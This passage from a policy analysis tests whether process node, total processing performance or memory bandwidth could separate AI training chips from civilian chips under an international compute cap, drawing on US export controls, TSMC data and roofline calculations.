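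| 7 nm | PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X at launch | AMD's Epyc processors of 2021 | Nvidia A100; Huawei Ascend 910C |
| 16 and 12 nm | Later versions of the first Nintendo Switch | | Nvidia V100 |
| 28 nm and older | PlayStation 4 and Xbox One at launch; most car microcontrollers | | Google's first TPU |

Phone processors have usually reached a new node before accelerators. Apple was selling 3 nm iPhones in 2023, when Nvidia's main accelerator was the 5 nm-class H100. According to Counterpoint Research (2025), phone and PC processors filled TSMC's 3 nm lines within five quarters of the start of mass production. In 2025, Apple's A19 used an improved 3 nm process (TweakTown, *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter*, 2025), while Nvidia's Blackwell still belonged to the 5 nm generation (heise online, *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*).

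Phone companies can move to a new process node first partly because their dies are small. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If a young process has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82 percent of phone dies measuring one square centimetre will have no defects, compared with only 20 percent of accelerator dies measuring eight square centimetres. Accelerator designers can switch off faulty blocks and sell the rest of the die, but they still gain from waiting until the process matures.

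The lag is now shrinking. AMD and Google adopted 3 nm before Nvidia, and AMD's MI400 will use 2 nm for its compute dies while Nvidia's Rubin uses 3 nm. Phones are also moving to 2 nm, and Beebom relays reports that Apple has booked half of TSMC's capacity at that node for 2026. A node limit strict enough to cover Blackwell would also cover every new iPhone processor since 2020.

### How the wafers divide

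Until recently, AI accounted for a small share of leading-edge production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers for their accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the estimate leaves out other accelerator designers and the ordinary processors and switches that surround accelerators in a data centre.

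AI's share of 3 nm output is now much larger. Chiam and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Their figures include data-centre processors and switches and cover only one node, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But both groups expect AI's share to rise as Nvidia and others move their accelerators to 3 nm.

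TSMC's accounts are consistent with this, although its categories are broad. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call (Chinese, English)* (2026), Wei said accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of revenue in 2025. High-performance computing, which also includes PC and server processors, accounted for 58 percent of revenue that year, and smartphones for 29 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, those shares were 68 and 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

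The newest nodes account for a larger share of TSMC's wafer revenue than of its wafers, because their wafers are more expensive. TechNode (2026) puts TSMC's 3 nm capacity in the second quarter at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, or roughly half a million over the quarter. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter, about 10 percent more than in the second. So 3 nm made up about an eighth of the second quarter's wafers but 30 percent of wafer revenue.

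The 3 nm node is not a good line between AI chips and other chips. A ban on 3 nm production in 2025 would mostly have affected phones and computers. By 2027 it could mostly affect AI, but any such ban would also have to cover 2 nm, and many of the phone processors leaving 3 nm are moving there.

### Accelerators without EUV

TSMC made the A100 on a 7 nm process that used only DUV lithography. Running at half their rated speed, a thousand A100s would take about ten and a half weeks to reach Scher and colleagues' training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while a thousand H100s would take a little over three weeks. A developer using chips made without EUV, such as the A100, therefore needs about three times as many chips or three times as long.

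Huawei is a more recent case. Its chips come mainly from SMIC, a Chinese foundry that cannot buy EUV machines. The Korea Herald reports that Chinese companies claim to be near 3 nm, but that most of their advanced production remains around 7 nm. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two 7 nm-class dies in one package and performs about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths of an H100's rate.

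Yield and volume have held Huawei back more than the speed of each chip. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 percent of its latest AI chips worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. SMIC may have improved on both figures since then. Huawei had also stockpiled dies that TSMC made for an intermediary, so its sales in those years overstate what SMIC could produce.

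China is trying to replace its imported lithography machines, beginning with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production of a domestic immersion machine had started. The manufacturer plans five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to bin.ua, and still imports some critical parts from Japan. By comparison, ASML expects to ship around 130 immersion machines in 2026. A bill in the US Congress would stop ASML from servicing the machines it has sold to SMIC and several other Chinese companies, which would make the domestic ones more important.

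A Chinese EUV machine is further away. Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, partly by taking apart older ASML equipment, according to Reuters reporting cited in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs). The prototype generates EUV light, but its mirrors are less precise than those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. It had produced none as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026). *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) describes new Chinese claims of a breakthrough in October. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that a single demonstration was possible but that a machine for mass production was unlikely within ten years.

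Huawei is also looking for ways to rely less on EUV. According to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date. He also described Logic Folding, a circuit layout that shortens signal paths and packs transistors more densely. Huawei already uses it in a phone processor, and expects its wider strategy to bring high-performance chips to the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. This is Huawei's forecast about its own technology, but if it proves even partly right, process node will become a poorer guide to what a chip can do.

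### A ban at 5 nm and below

An agreement that banned all production at 5 nm and below would stop Blackwell, Rubin and every current Google and Amazon accelerator in the table. It would also stop the processes that brought in 69 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (8 percent from 2 nm, 33 percent from 3 nm and 28 percent from 5 nm), based on figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Much of that revenue comes from phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

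Phones alone account for about 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. At around 600 dies of one square centimetre per wafer, that is enough for roughly 250 million processors. Phone makers would have to return to 7 nm, which Apple last used for a new flagship phone in 2019. Smartphones would still be available, but with slower processors or shorter battery life, and foundries would need enough 7 nm capacity to supply them. Early versions of the current PlayStation and Xbox would be unaffected.

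A ban on EUV itself would also hurt memory production. Samsung and SK Hynix are buying EUV machines, and ASML's chief executive says memory makers are replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because the single exposures cost less. A ban would make ordinary memory for phones and laptops more expensive to produce, even though no AI accelerator is involved.

The A100 and the Ascend 910C would remain legal, and so would any new accelerator designed for 7 nm. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an A100. If 40 are good enough to sell, 100,000 wafers yield 4 million chips, with the combined TPP of about 1.26 million H100s. TSMC processes that many 3 nm wafers in less than three weeks, and Wei says it can shift capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. Accelerator makers would still need enough HBM and advanced packaging, but a node ban would not limit the supply of either.

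The ban therefore fails the separation and quantity tests, even though it would cost civilian users a lot. Users of permitted chips would pay more for electricity and need larger clusters. These costs would slow a poorly funded developer more than a government.

### A ban at 16 nm and below

Moving the ban up to 16 nm closes most of that gap. It would cover the A100, the Ascend 910C and even Nvidia's V100, the 12 nm chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. It would not cover Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip built only for inference. That TPU performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 736, so matching one H100 takes more than 21 of them. A designer working at 28 nm today could do better, but would still need far more silicon and electricity than a rival with current chips.

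This ban would do enormous damage to the civilian chip industry and its customers. It would cover processes at 7 nm and below, which accounted for 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and everything the company makes between 7 and 16 nm. Phone makers would have to return to 28 nm, the node used for the 2013 iPhone 5s, and console makers to the level of the first PlayStation 4. Data centres would lose modern processors and network switches as well as their accelerators.

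The ban would still allow simple car controllers, power chips and many sensors. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) puts cars at 4 percent of TSMC's revenue, so those products would replace little of the company's lost revenue. The ban resembles a uranium enrichment limit of 3 percent, which is too low for ordinary power stations.

### Node as an outer boundary

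Node is more useful for deciding which factories to inspect, which does not require banning any products. Advanced plants accept inspection and continue to make phone processors, while less advanced plants are mostly left alone. The burden on civilian industry falls from lost products to the expense of inspections and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

Such a boundary would greatly reduce inspectors' work. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm for 2025 chips. TSMC alone now ships more wafers than that in a quarter, most of them at older nodes. Inspectors would also have to cover 7 and 16 nm, but they could ignore most of the industry that makes sensors, power chips and simple controllers.

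The boundary should be near 16 nm, because a boundary at 5 nm would not cover the Ascend chips that SMIC makes. At about 16 nm, foundries also switched from flat transistors to ones with a raised fin, a change that a laboratory can see in a cross-section of the chip. This gives inspectors more reliable evidence than a node name. American foundry rules already attach a presumption to chips at 16/14 nm and below, and one draft treaty uses 28 nm.

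American controls on chipmaking equipment also depend on node. They aim to keep China from producing "advanced-node" chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) describes them as calibrated to avoid significant harm to global commercial supply chains. This is the regulator's own assessment, but it is plausible for controls aimed at one country because factories elsewhere can still supply the world's phones. Under a worldwide production ban, those factories would have to stop too.

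Plants just outside the boundary would still need occasional checks. A factory making 28 nm chips may own the same type of immersion machine that SMIC uses for 7 nm, so its owner could cross the boundary without buying a new scanner. The factory would need more etching and deposition equipment and considerable experience, and inspectors could watch for unusual purchases. HBM would need separate rules because logic nodes don't describe the processes memory makers use. The parties would also have to review the boundary if Huawei's methods or anyone else's produced capable accelerators on older nodes.

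Phone processors and AI accelerators inside the boundary are often made on the same process node, so inspectors would have to examine the chips themselves to decide which count toward a cap.

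## Testing arithmetic performance as the line

An inspector trying to tell AI chips from phone processors made in the same plant could start by checking how fast each chip calculates. American export controls already use this speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), and treaty drafts tend to borrow the measure. A speed threshold would work like the uranium line only if slow chips were of little use for training AI even in very large numbers.

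### Why regulators count operations

The size of a training run is the product of four factors:

operations = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a large run. Of the four factors, only rated speed is a property of the chip itself, so a production limit would naturally restrict it. Manufacturers publish it, and regulators can use it to compare a GPU with a TPU or any other design.

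TPP can also be added up across chips, so governments can use it to limit total computing power. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set a ceiling of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for most countries through 2027, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies and certain others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations,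 the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the American criteria to define an AI chip "for the sake of simplicity". They note that the United States had to revise those criteria because AI chips were hard to define, and they warn that frontier developers may not always depend on specialised hardware.

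### The American thresholds

Entry 3A090 of the US control list sets the limits for processors. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 has two tiers, and a chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's conditions.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
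| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, in practice those made at about 16 nm or below, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap dies made on an older process. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4.

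Neither tier covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centres. Gaming chips at or above 4,800 are in the upper tier, but sellers can use licence exceptions for them, as they can for data-centre chips in the lower tier.

The thresholds have not changed since October 2023. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed only dates in a note to the entry, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) does not list a change to the speed thresholds among the main effects of the November rule.

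The first version, from October 2022, combined the 4,800 limit with a limit on interconnect speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with the current two tiers. According to Mondaq, density replaced interconnect speed, and regulators wanted, among other things, to close loopholes.

A designer can get around a limit on speed alone by dividing a fast chip into slower ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal parts and sold each in its own package, each part would have a TPP of 3,956, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the upper tier. If Nvidia cut the design into ten, each part would have a TPP of 1,582 and would escape both tiers, because the density rule does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. The rule makes it harder to replace fast chips with many slow ones, but does not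 prevent it.

Uranium's limit was based on critical mass, while these limits seem to be based on a product, the Nvidia A100. It has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0, just above the limits of 4,800 and 5.92. A later threshold also closely matches an existing product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet a memory limit, and names as an example AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

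### Chips designed to stay under the limits

Nvidia responded to the 2023 thresholds with several products for the Chinese market. The figures below are calculated from their die sizes and advertised speeds.

| Product | TPP | Density | Limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 D, gaming card | 4,750 | 6.3 | 4,800, for chips not sold for data centres |
| RTX 4090 D, gaming card | 4,708 | 7.7 | 4,800, for chips not sold for data centres |
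| H20, data-centre accelerator | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400 TPP and a density of 3.2 |
| L20, data-centre accelerator | 1,912 | 3.1 | a density of 3.2 |
| L2, data-centre accelerator | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 TPP |

The density rule constrains data-centre chips. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of both tiers, more than three times the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia instead gave the H20 15 percent of an H100's TPP on a die of the same size. Under a production cap, a rule like this would make designers use far more of a factory's output for each unit of speed, unless they kept TPP below 1,600.

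The RTX 5090 D gaming card has as many processing cores as the unrestricted RTX 5090 and runs games at nearly the same speed, so Nvidia appears to have restricted its AI arithmetic without making a smaller chip. If an owner could remove that restriction, the card would fail the upgrade test. Nvidia placed a similar restriction on the RTX 3060 in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally lifted it by releasing a driver that did not enforce it. A restriction built permanently into the silicon at the factory would be harder to remove.

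### From laptops to data centres

The next table compares chips across the market. TPP counts only dense arithmetic, so the speeds Nvidia advertises for its graphics cards must be halved.

| Chip | Main use | Trillion operations per second × bit length | TPP | H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Data centres | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Data centres | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
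| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 1 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 0.42 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 Laptop | Gaming laptops | 912 × 4 | 3,648 | 0.23 |
| Sony PlayStation 5 Pro | Games console | 300 × 8 | 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Intel Panther Lake, top version | Ordinary laptops | 180 × 8 | 1,440 | 0.09 |

Other chips fill the space between Nvidia's Rubin and consumer products, which leaves no obvious room for a line. Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, has a TPP almost 100 times that of the laptop processor and 21 times that of the best gaming card. But from the B200 down, no chip in the table is more than 2.3 times as fast as the next, and several accelerators not in the table fall among the consumer products. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, and the A100 has 4,992, which puts the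 A100 below an RTX 5090. The H20, which Nvidia built for AI data centres, is slightly slower than a PlayStation 5 Pro.

A limit of 10,000 would cover the H100 but none of the consumer products in the table. It would also miss the A100, the H20 and any new accelerator designed to stay just below it. A limit of 1,600 would cover those chips, but also the console and the gaming laptop. The United States avoids this problem by exempting slower chips that are not meant for data centres. That exemption depends on the maker's intent, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the chip. Nvidia, for example, uses the same die design in the RTX 5090 and in a server version of the RTX PRO 6000.

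People who favour strict limits accept that the top of the consumer range is close to the H100. A contributor to a draft treaty wrote in an online discussion that the difference is probably less than tenfold, and expected the treaty to class some desktop graphics processors as AI chips. The contributor found that tolerable but thought a ban on consumer laptops would be very costly or even impossible. In the same comment, the contributor roughly guessed that the H100 has 3 to 300 times the performance of most laptops on AI tasks, but could not support this with a published comparison.

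The estimates vary partly because the answer depends on the kind of arithmetic. An RTX 5090 is faster than an H100 on ordinary 32-bit calculations, which games also use. But training mostly uses matrix circuits that multiply short numbers and add up the results in 32-bit form to limit rounding errors. Nvidia's gaming cards do this at half speed. An RTX 5090 therefore performs about 209 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. The H100 is 4.7 times as fast at this arithmetic, although its TPP is only 2.4 times as high. An agreement could require 32-bit addition in its speed test, which would widen the gap a little.

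### Replacing fast chips with slow ones

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, since 100 × 16 = 1,600. Ten of them match an H100 on paper. Ten thousand of them at 40 percent utilisation would perform

10,000 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

and would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer who was willing to wait four months could do it with 2,500.

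Uranium enriched to 5 percent won't explode in any quantity, whereas every slow chip adds something to a training run, though each adds less as the chips spend more time exchanging data. Slow chips are more like uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, for which Hafstad wanted a mass limit as well. Even in that range, a bomb-maker needs extra uranium-235 to make up for the lower enrichment, while ten chips at a tenth of the speed can do as much arithmetic as one full-speed chip.

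OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, chips that would fall outside both American tiers today, with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. The training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a third of the proposed limit.

Frontier models now need much more. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of certain models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To reach that figure in 29 days, a developer would need a million chips with a TPP of 1,600, compared with about 100,000 H100s. A speed limit would therefore make the largest runs harder, although better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold each year.

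### What the extra chips cost

Defenders of a speed limit can reply that a developer with slow chips pays more for electricity, cables and buildings, and that a larger site is easier to find. Huawei's clusters give some idea of the size of this penalty. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell GPUs. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated their performance and power use:

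| System | Chips | Dense 16-bit operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300,000 trillion | 559 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180,000 trillion | 145 kW |

Huawei's system is faster overall, but it needs more than five times as many chips, and each operation takes about 2.3 times as much electricity. In September 2025 Huawei announced a larger system for late 2026 with 8,192 newer Ascend chips, which would fill 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres. These clusters suggest that a country with enough power and money can make up for slower chips by using more of them. They don't show how well this would work with chips at 1,600, because the 910C is almost eight times as fast.

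Nvidia's RTX 5070, a gaming card, is a test nearer the limit. It has a TPP of 1,976, and the American limits do not apply to it because Nvidia does not sell it for data centres. Eight of them match an H100's TPP, but with 32-bit addition a developer would need 16. At the 2025 launch price of $549, 16 cards cost about $8,800, while an H100 has commonly sold for $25,000 or more. The 16 cards draw about 4 kilowatts at full load, compared with 0.7 for the H100. Running them all year instead of an H100 would add about $2,300 to the electricity bill at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

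So the slow chips are cheaper to buy, and their higher power bills would take years to cancel out the savings. The comparison leaves out the additional servers and network equipment. It also assumes that the cards reach the same utilisation as H100s, which is unlikely for a large model because their memory and links are much slower. A cap would probably raise their price too, as developers competed with gamers for them. But none of these obstacles is like the physical barrier that stops a country from making a bomb out of reactor fuel.

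A cluster of slow chips can be harder to hide than an equally powerful cluster of fast ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide a cluster of that size. Fifty thousand chips, each a tenth as fast and together matching their speed, would need about 18 megawatts if each operation took three times the energy. The site would then be among the world's larger data centres, since Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 exceed 10 megawatts. A developer could still divide the chips among several sites. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each train a model together at 30 percent extra cost, which they consider well within the budget of a government trying to evade an agreement.

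Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about consumer hardware. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who collected enough gaming cards for a large training run, even though cryptocurrency miners have already pooled large numbers of machines and monitoring cards in people's homes would raise serious privacy problems. Detection seems plausible for cards that pass through ordinary shops, but less so if a government takes them straight from a factory in its own country.

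A slow chip can also be energy-efficient. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,940, draws only 72 watts and on paper does more arithmetic per watt than an H100. Gaming cards use more energy partly because Nvidia runs them at high clock speeds, and Huawei's chips do partly because they are made on an older process node. A designer who wanted to sell AI chips under a TPP limit of 1,600 could avoid both problems.

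Such a chip would also be cheap to make. At the H100's performance density, a TPP of just under 1,600 takes about 82 square millimetres of silicon, less than many phone processors use. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 85 percent of dies that size would have no defects, a far larger share than for H100-sized dies. A factory could therefore get at least as much AI arithmetic from each wafer by making permitted chips, though it would have to package, connect and power ten times as many.

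Lowering the limit would make it harder to match an H100 by combining permitted chips, but there is little room to lower it before it covers laptop processors. Intel's best laptop processor has a TPP of 1,440, so eleven of them match the TPP of an H100. To require 100 permitted chips for each H100, the limit would have to be about 158, roughly a ninth of that laptop processor's TPP.

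## Testing memory bandwidth as the line between training and inference hardware

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under American limits on chip speed. It has only 15 percent of an H100's TPP, yet it can generate text slightly faster because that depends mainly on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Negotiators could cover such chips by also limiting memory bandwidth. More ambitiously, they could use speed and bandwidth together to separate training hardware, which an agreement would cap, from inference hardware, which it would leave unrestricted, as the uranium line does with reactor fuel.

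### The roofline model

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves:

arithmetic intensity = operations / bytes moved to or from memory

Every chip has a matching ratio of its own, its rated speed divided by its memory bandwidth. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, calls this the machine balance. For the H100 it is

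989 trillion operations per second / 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 operations per byte

A program with an intensity below 295 is memory-bound on an H100, which means that the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data. Above 295 the program is compute-bound, and faster memory would not help it. The roofline model combines the two cases:

highest possible speed = the smaller of (rated speed) and (bandwidth × intensity)

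On a graph, this limit rises with intensity until it levels off at the rated speed. Real programs fall somewhat below it.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 corresponds to 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second (2,368 / 16). Nvidia lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes a second, so its balance is 148 / 4.0, or 37 operations per byte. That bandwidth is consistent with the H100's, since the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and a fifth more memory stacks of the same speed would deliver 4.02 terabytes a second.

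### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Engineers call these two phases prefill and decode.

A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. For every token, the chip uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. When it processes a prompt of 4,000 tokens, a stage called prefill, it reads the weights once for all the tokens. It therefore performs 8,000 operations with each two-byte weight, an intensity of about 4,000 operations per byte. That is far above the balance of either chip, so arithmetic speed limits performance. Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, is similar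 because each chip processes thousands of tokens at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as similar to training for this reason.

In decode, the chip reads all 16 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. It performs only two operations with each two-byte weight, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, an H100 can perform at most 3.35 trillion operations a second, about a third of one percent of its rated speed, while an H20 can perform up to 4 trillion.

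Companies improve on this by writing answers to many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. With 64 conversations, the intensity of the work that uses the weights rises to 64. But larger batches do not help with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, because each conversation has its own cache and the chip has to read it again for every new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache for an 8-billion-weight model is 0.54 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes, more than the weights themselves, for one of 128,000.

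The table lists the shortest possible times for the 8-billion-weight model in these cases, calculated with the roofline model. The calculations leave out some smaller steps.

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt of 4,000 tokens | 65 milliseconds | 432 milliseconds |
| Write the next token in one conversation | 4.8 milliseconds | 4.0 milliseconds |
| Write the next token in each of 64 conversations of about 4,000 tokens | 15.0 milliseconds | 12.6 milliseconds |

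The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to read the prompt but about a sixth less time for each generation step. It loses this advantage in generation when it handles many short conversations at once. With 300 conversations of only 500 tokens each, the caches are small and the batch is large, so arithmetic speed limits the H20, which needs 32 milliseconds per step compared with about 11 for the H100. The H20 does best with long conversations, which are becoming more common. Ma and Patterson point out that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, put extra strain on memory.

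According to Ma and Patterson, prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (generating the answer) often run on different servers, so a company could also use a few fast chips for prefill and many chips like the H20 for decode.

### American limits on bandwidth

The 2023 export rules let Nvidia sell the H20 to China because they contained no limit on memory. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the United States halted those exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia told investors in April that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. American officials had apparently concluded that processing speed alone was the wrong test for this chip.

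The Bureau of Industry and Security added bandwidth to its published rules for finished chips in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales to China. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the standard type of working memory and includes HBM. The total covers DRAM both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot lower the figure by moving memory onto the circuit board. The bureau presumes it will refuse a licence for a chip that exceeds either ceiling.

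The bandwidth ceiling seems to follow existing products, as the speed thresholds do. Nvidia's H200, which the rule names alongside AMD's MI325X, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X reaches about 6,000, and Nvidia's next-generation B200 about 8,000. The H20 would fall well below both ceilings, so the rule does not treat being good at generation as a danger in itself.

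The rule also limits quantity, as Hafstad's did for uranium. For each chip, the total TPP exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP that the chip's maker has shipped to American customers.

Few sales followed at first. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Kessler called exports so far "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China also granted case by case. Most of the chips the United States had approved for them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

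Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H100's generation in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The United States had approved nearly 880,000 chips under the rule, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Chinese import policy therefore seems to have limited sales of approved chips more than American policy did, and sales so far offer little evidence on whether 6,500 is a sensible ceiling.

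The United States has not applied the idea consistently. According to Morrison Foerster, its November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres sets the threshold in TPP alone. A data centre can therefore replace H100s with H200s and gain 43 percent more memory bandwidth without moving closer to the limit.

### A bandwidth limit across the market

The next table ranks chips by memory bandwidth. The figures for the A100 and the Apple chip come from a hardware tutorial, *roofline performance modeling*, and the others from manufacturers' specifications. GDDR is the memory on graphics cards, and LPDDR is the low-power memory in phones and laptops. The last column is the machine balance, in operations per byte.

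| Chip | Main use | Memory | Terabytes per second | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Data centres | HBM | 8.0 | 281 |
| Nvidia H200 | Data centres | HBM | 4.8 | 206 |
| Nvidia H20 | Data centres | HBM | 4.0 | 37 |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | HBM | 3.35 | 295 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | Data centres | HBM | 2.04 | 153 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | GDDR | 1.79 | 117 |
| Nvidia L20 | Data centres | GDDR | 0.86 | 138 |
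| Apple M2 Ultra | Desktop computers | LPDDR | 0.80 | 34 |

The balance cannot serve as a line, because Nvidia's chip for AI data centres and Apple's desktop processor have almost the same balance. Bandwidth itself works better, because the A100 and the H20 both have more of it than the best gaming card, despite their lower TPP. A limit of 1.9 terabytes a second would cover every HBM chip in the table and none of the consumer products.

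That limit would leave very little margin on either side, though. The first version of the A100, with 40 gigabytes of memory, had a bandwidth of only about 1.56 terabytes a second, so it would be permitted. The current GDDR standard allows up to 192 gigabytes a second per memory chip, and the RTX 5090 carries 16 memory chips. A future gaming card with the same layout could therefore reach 3.07 terabytes a second and exceed the limit, even if buyers used it for the same things as today's cards.

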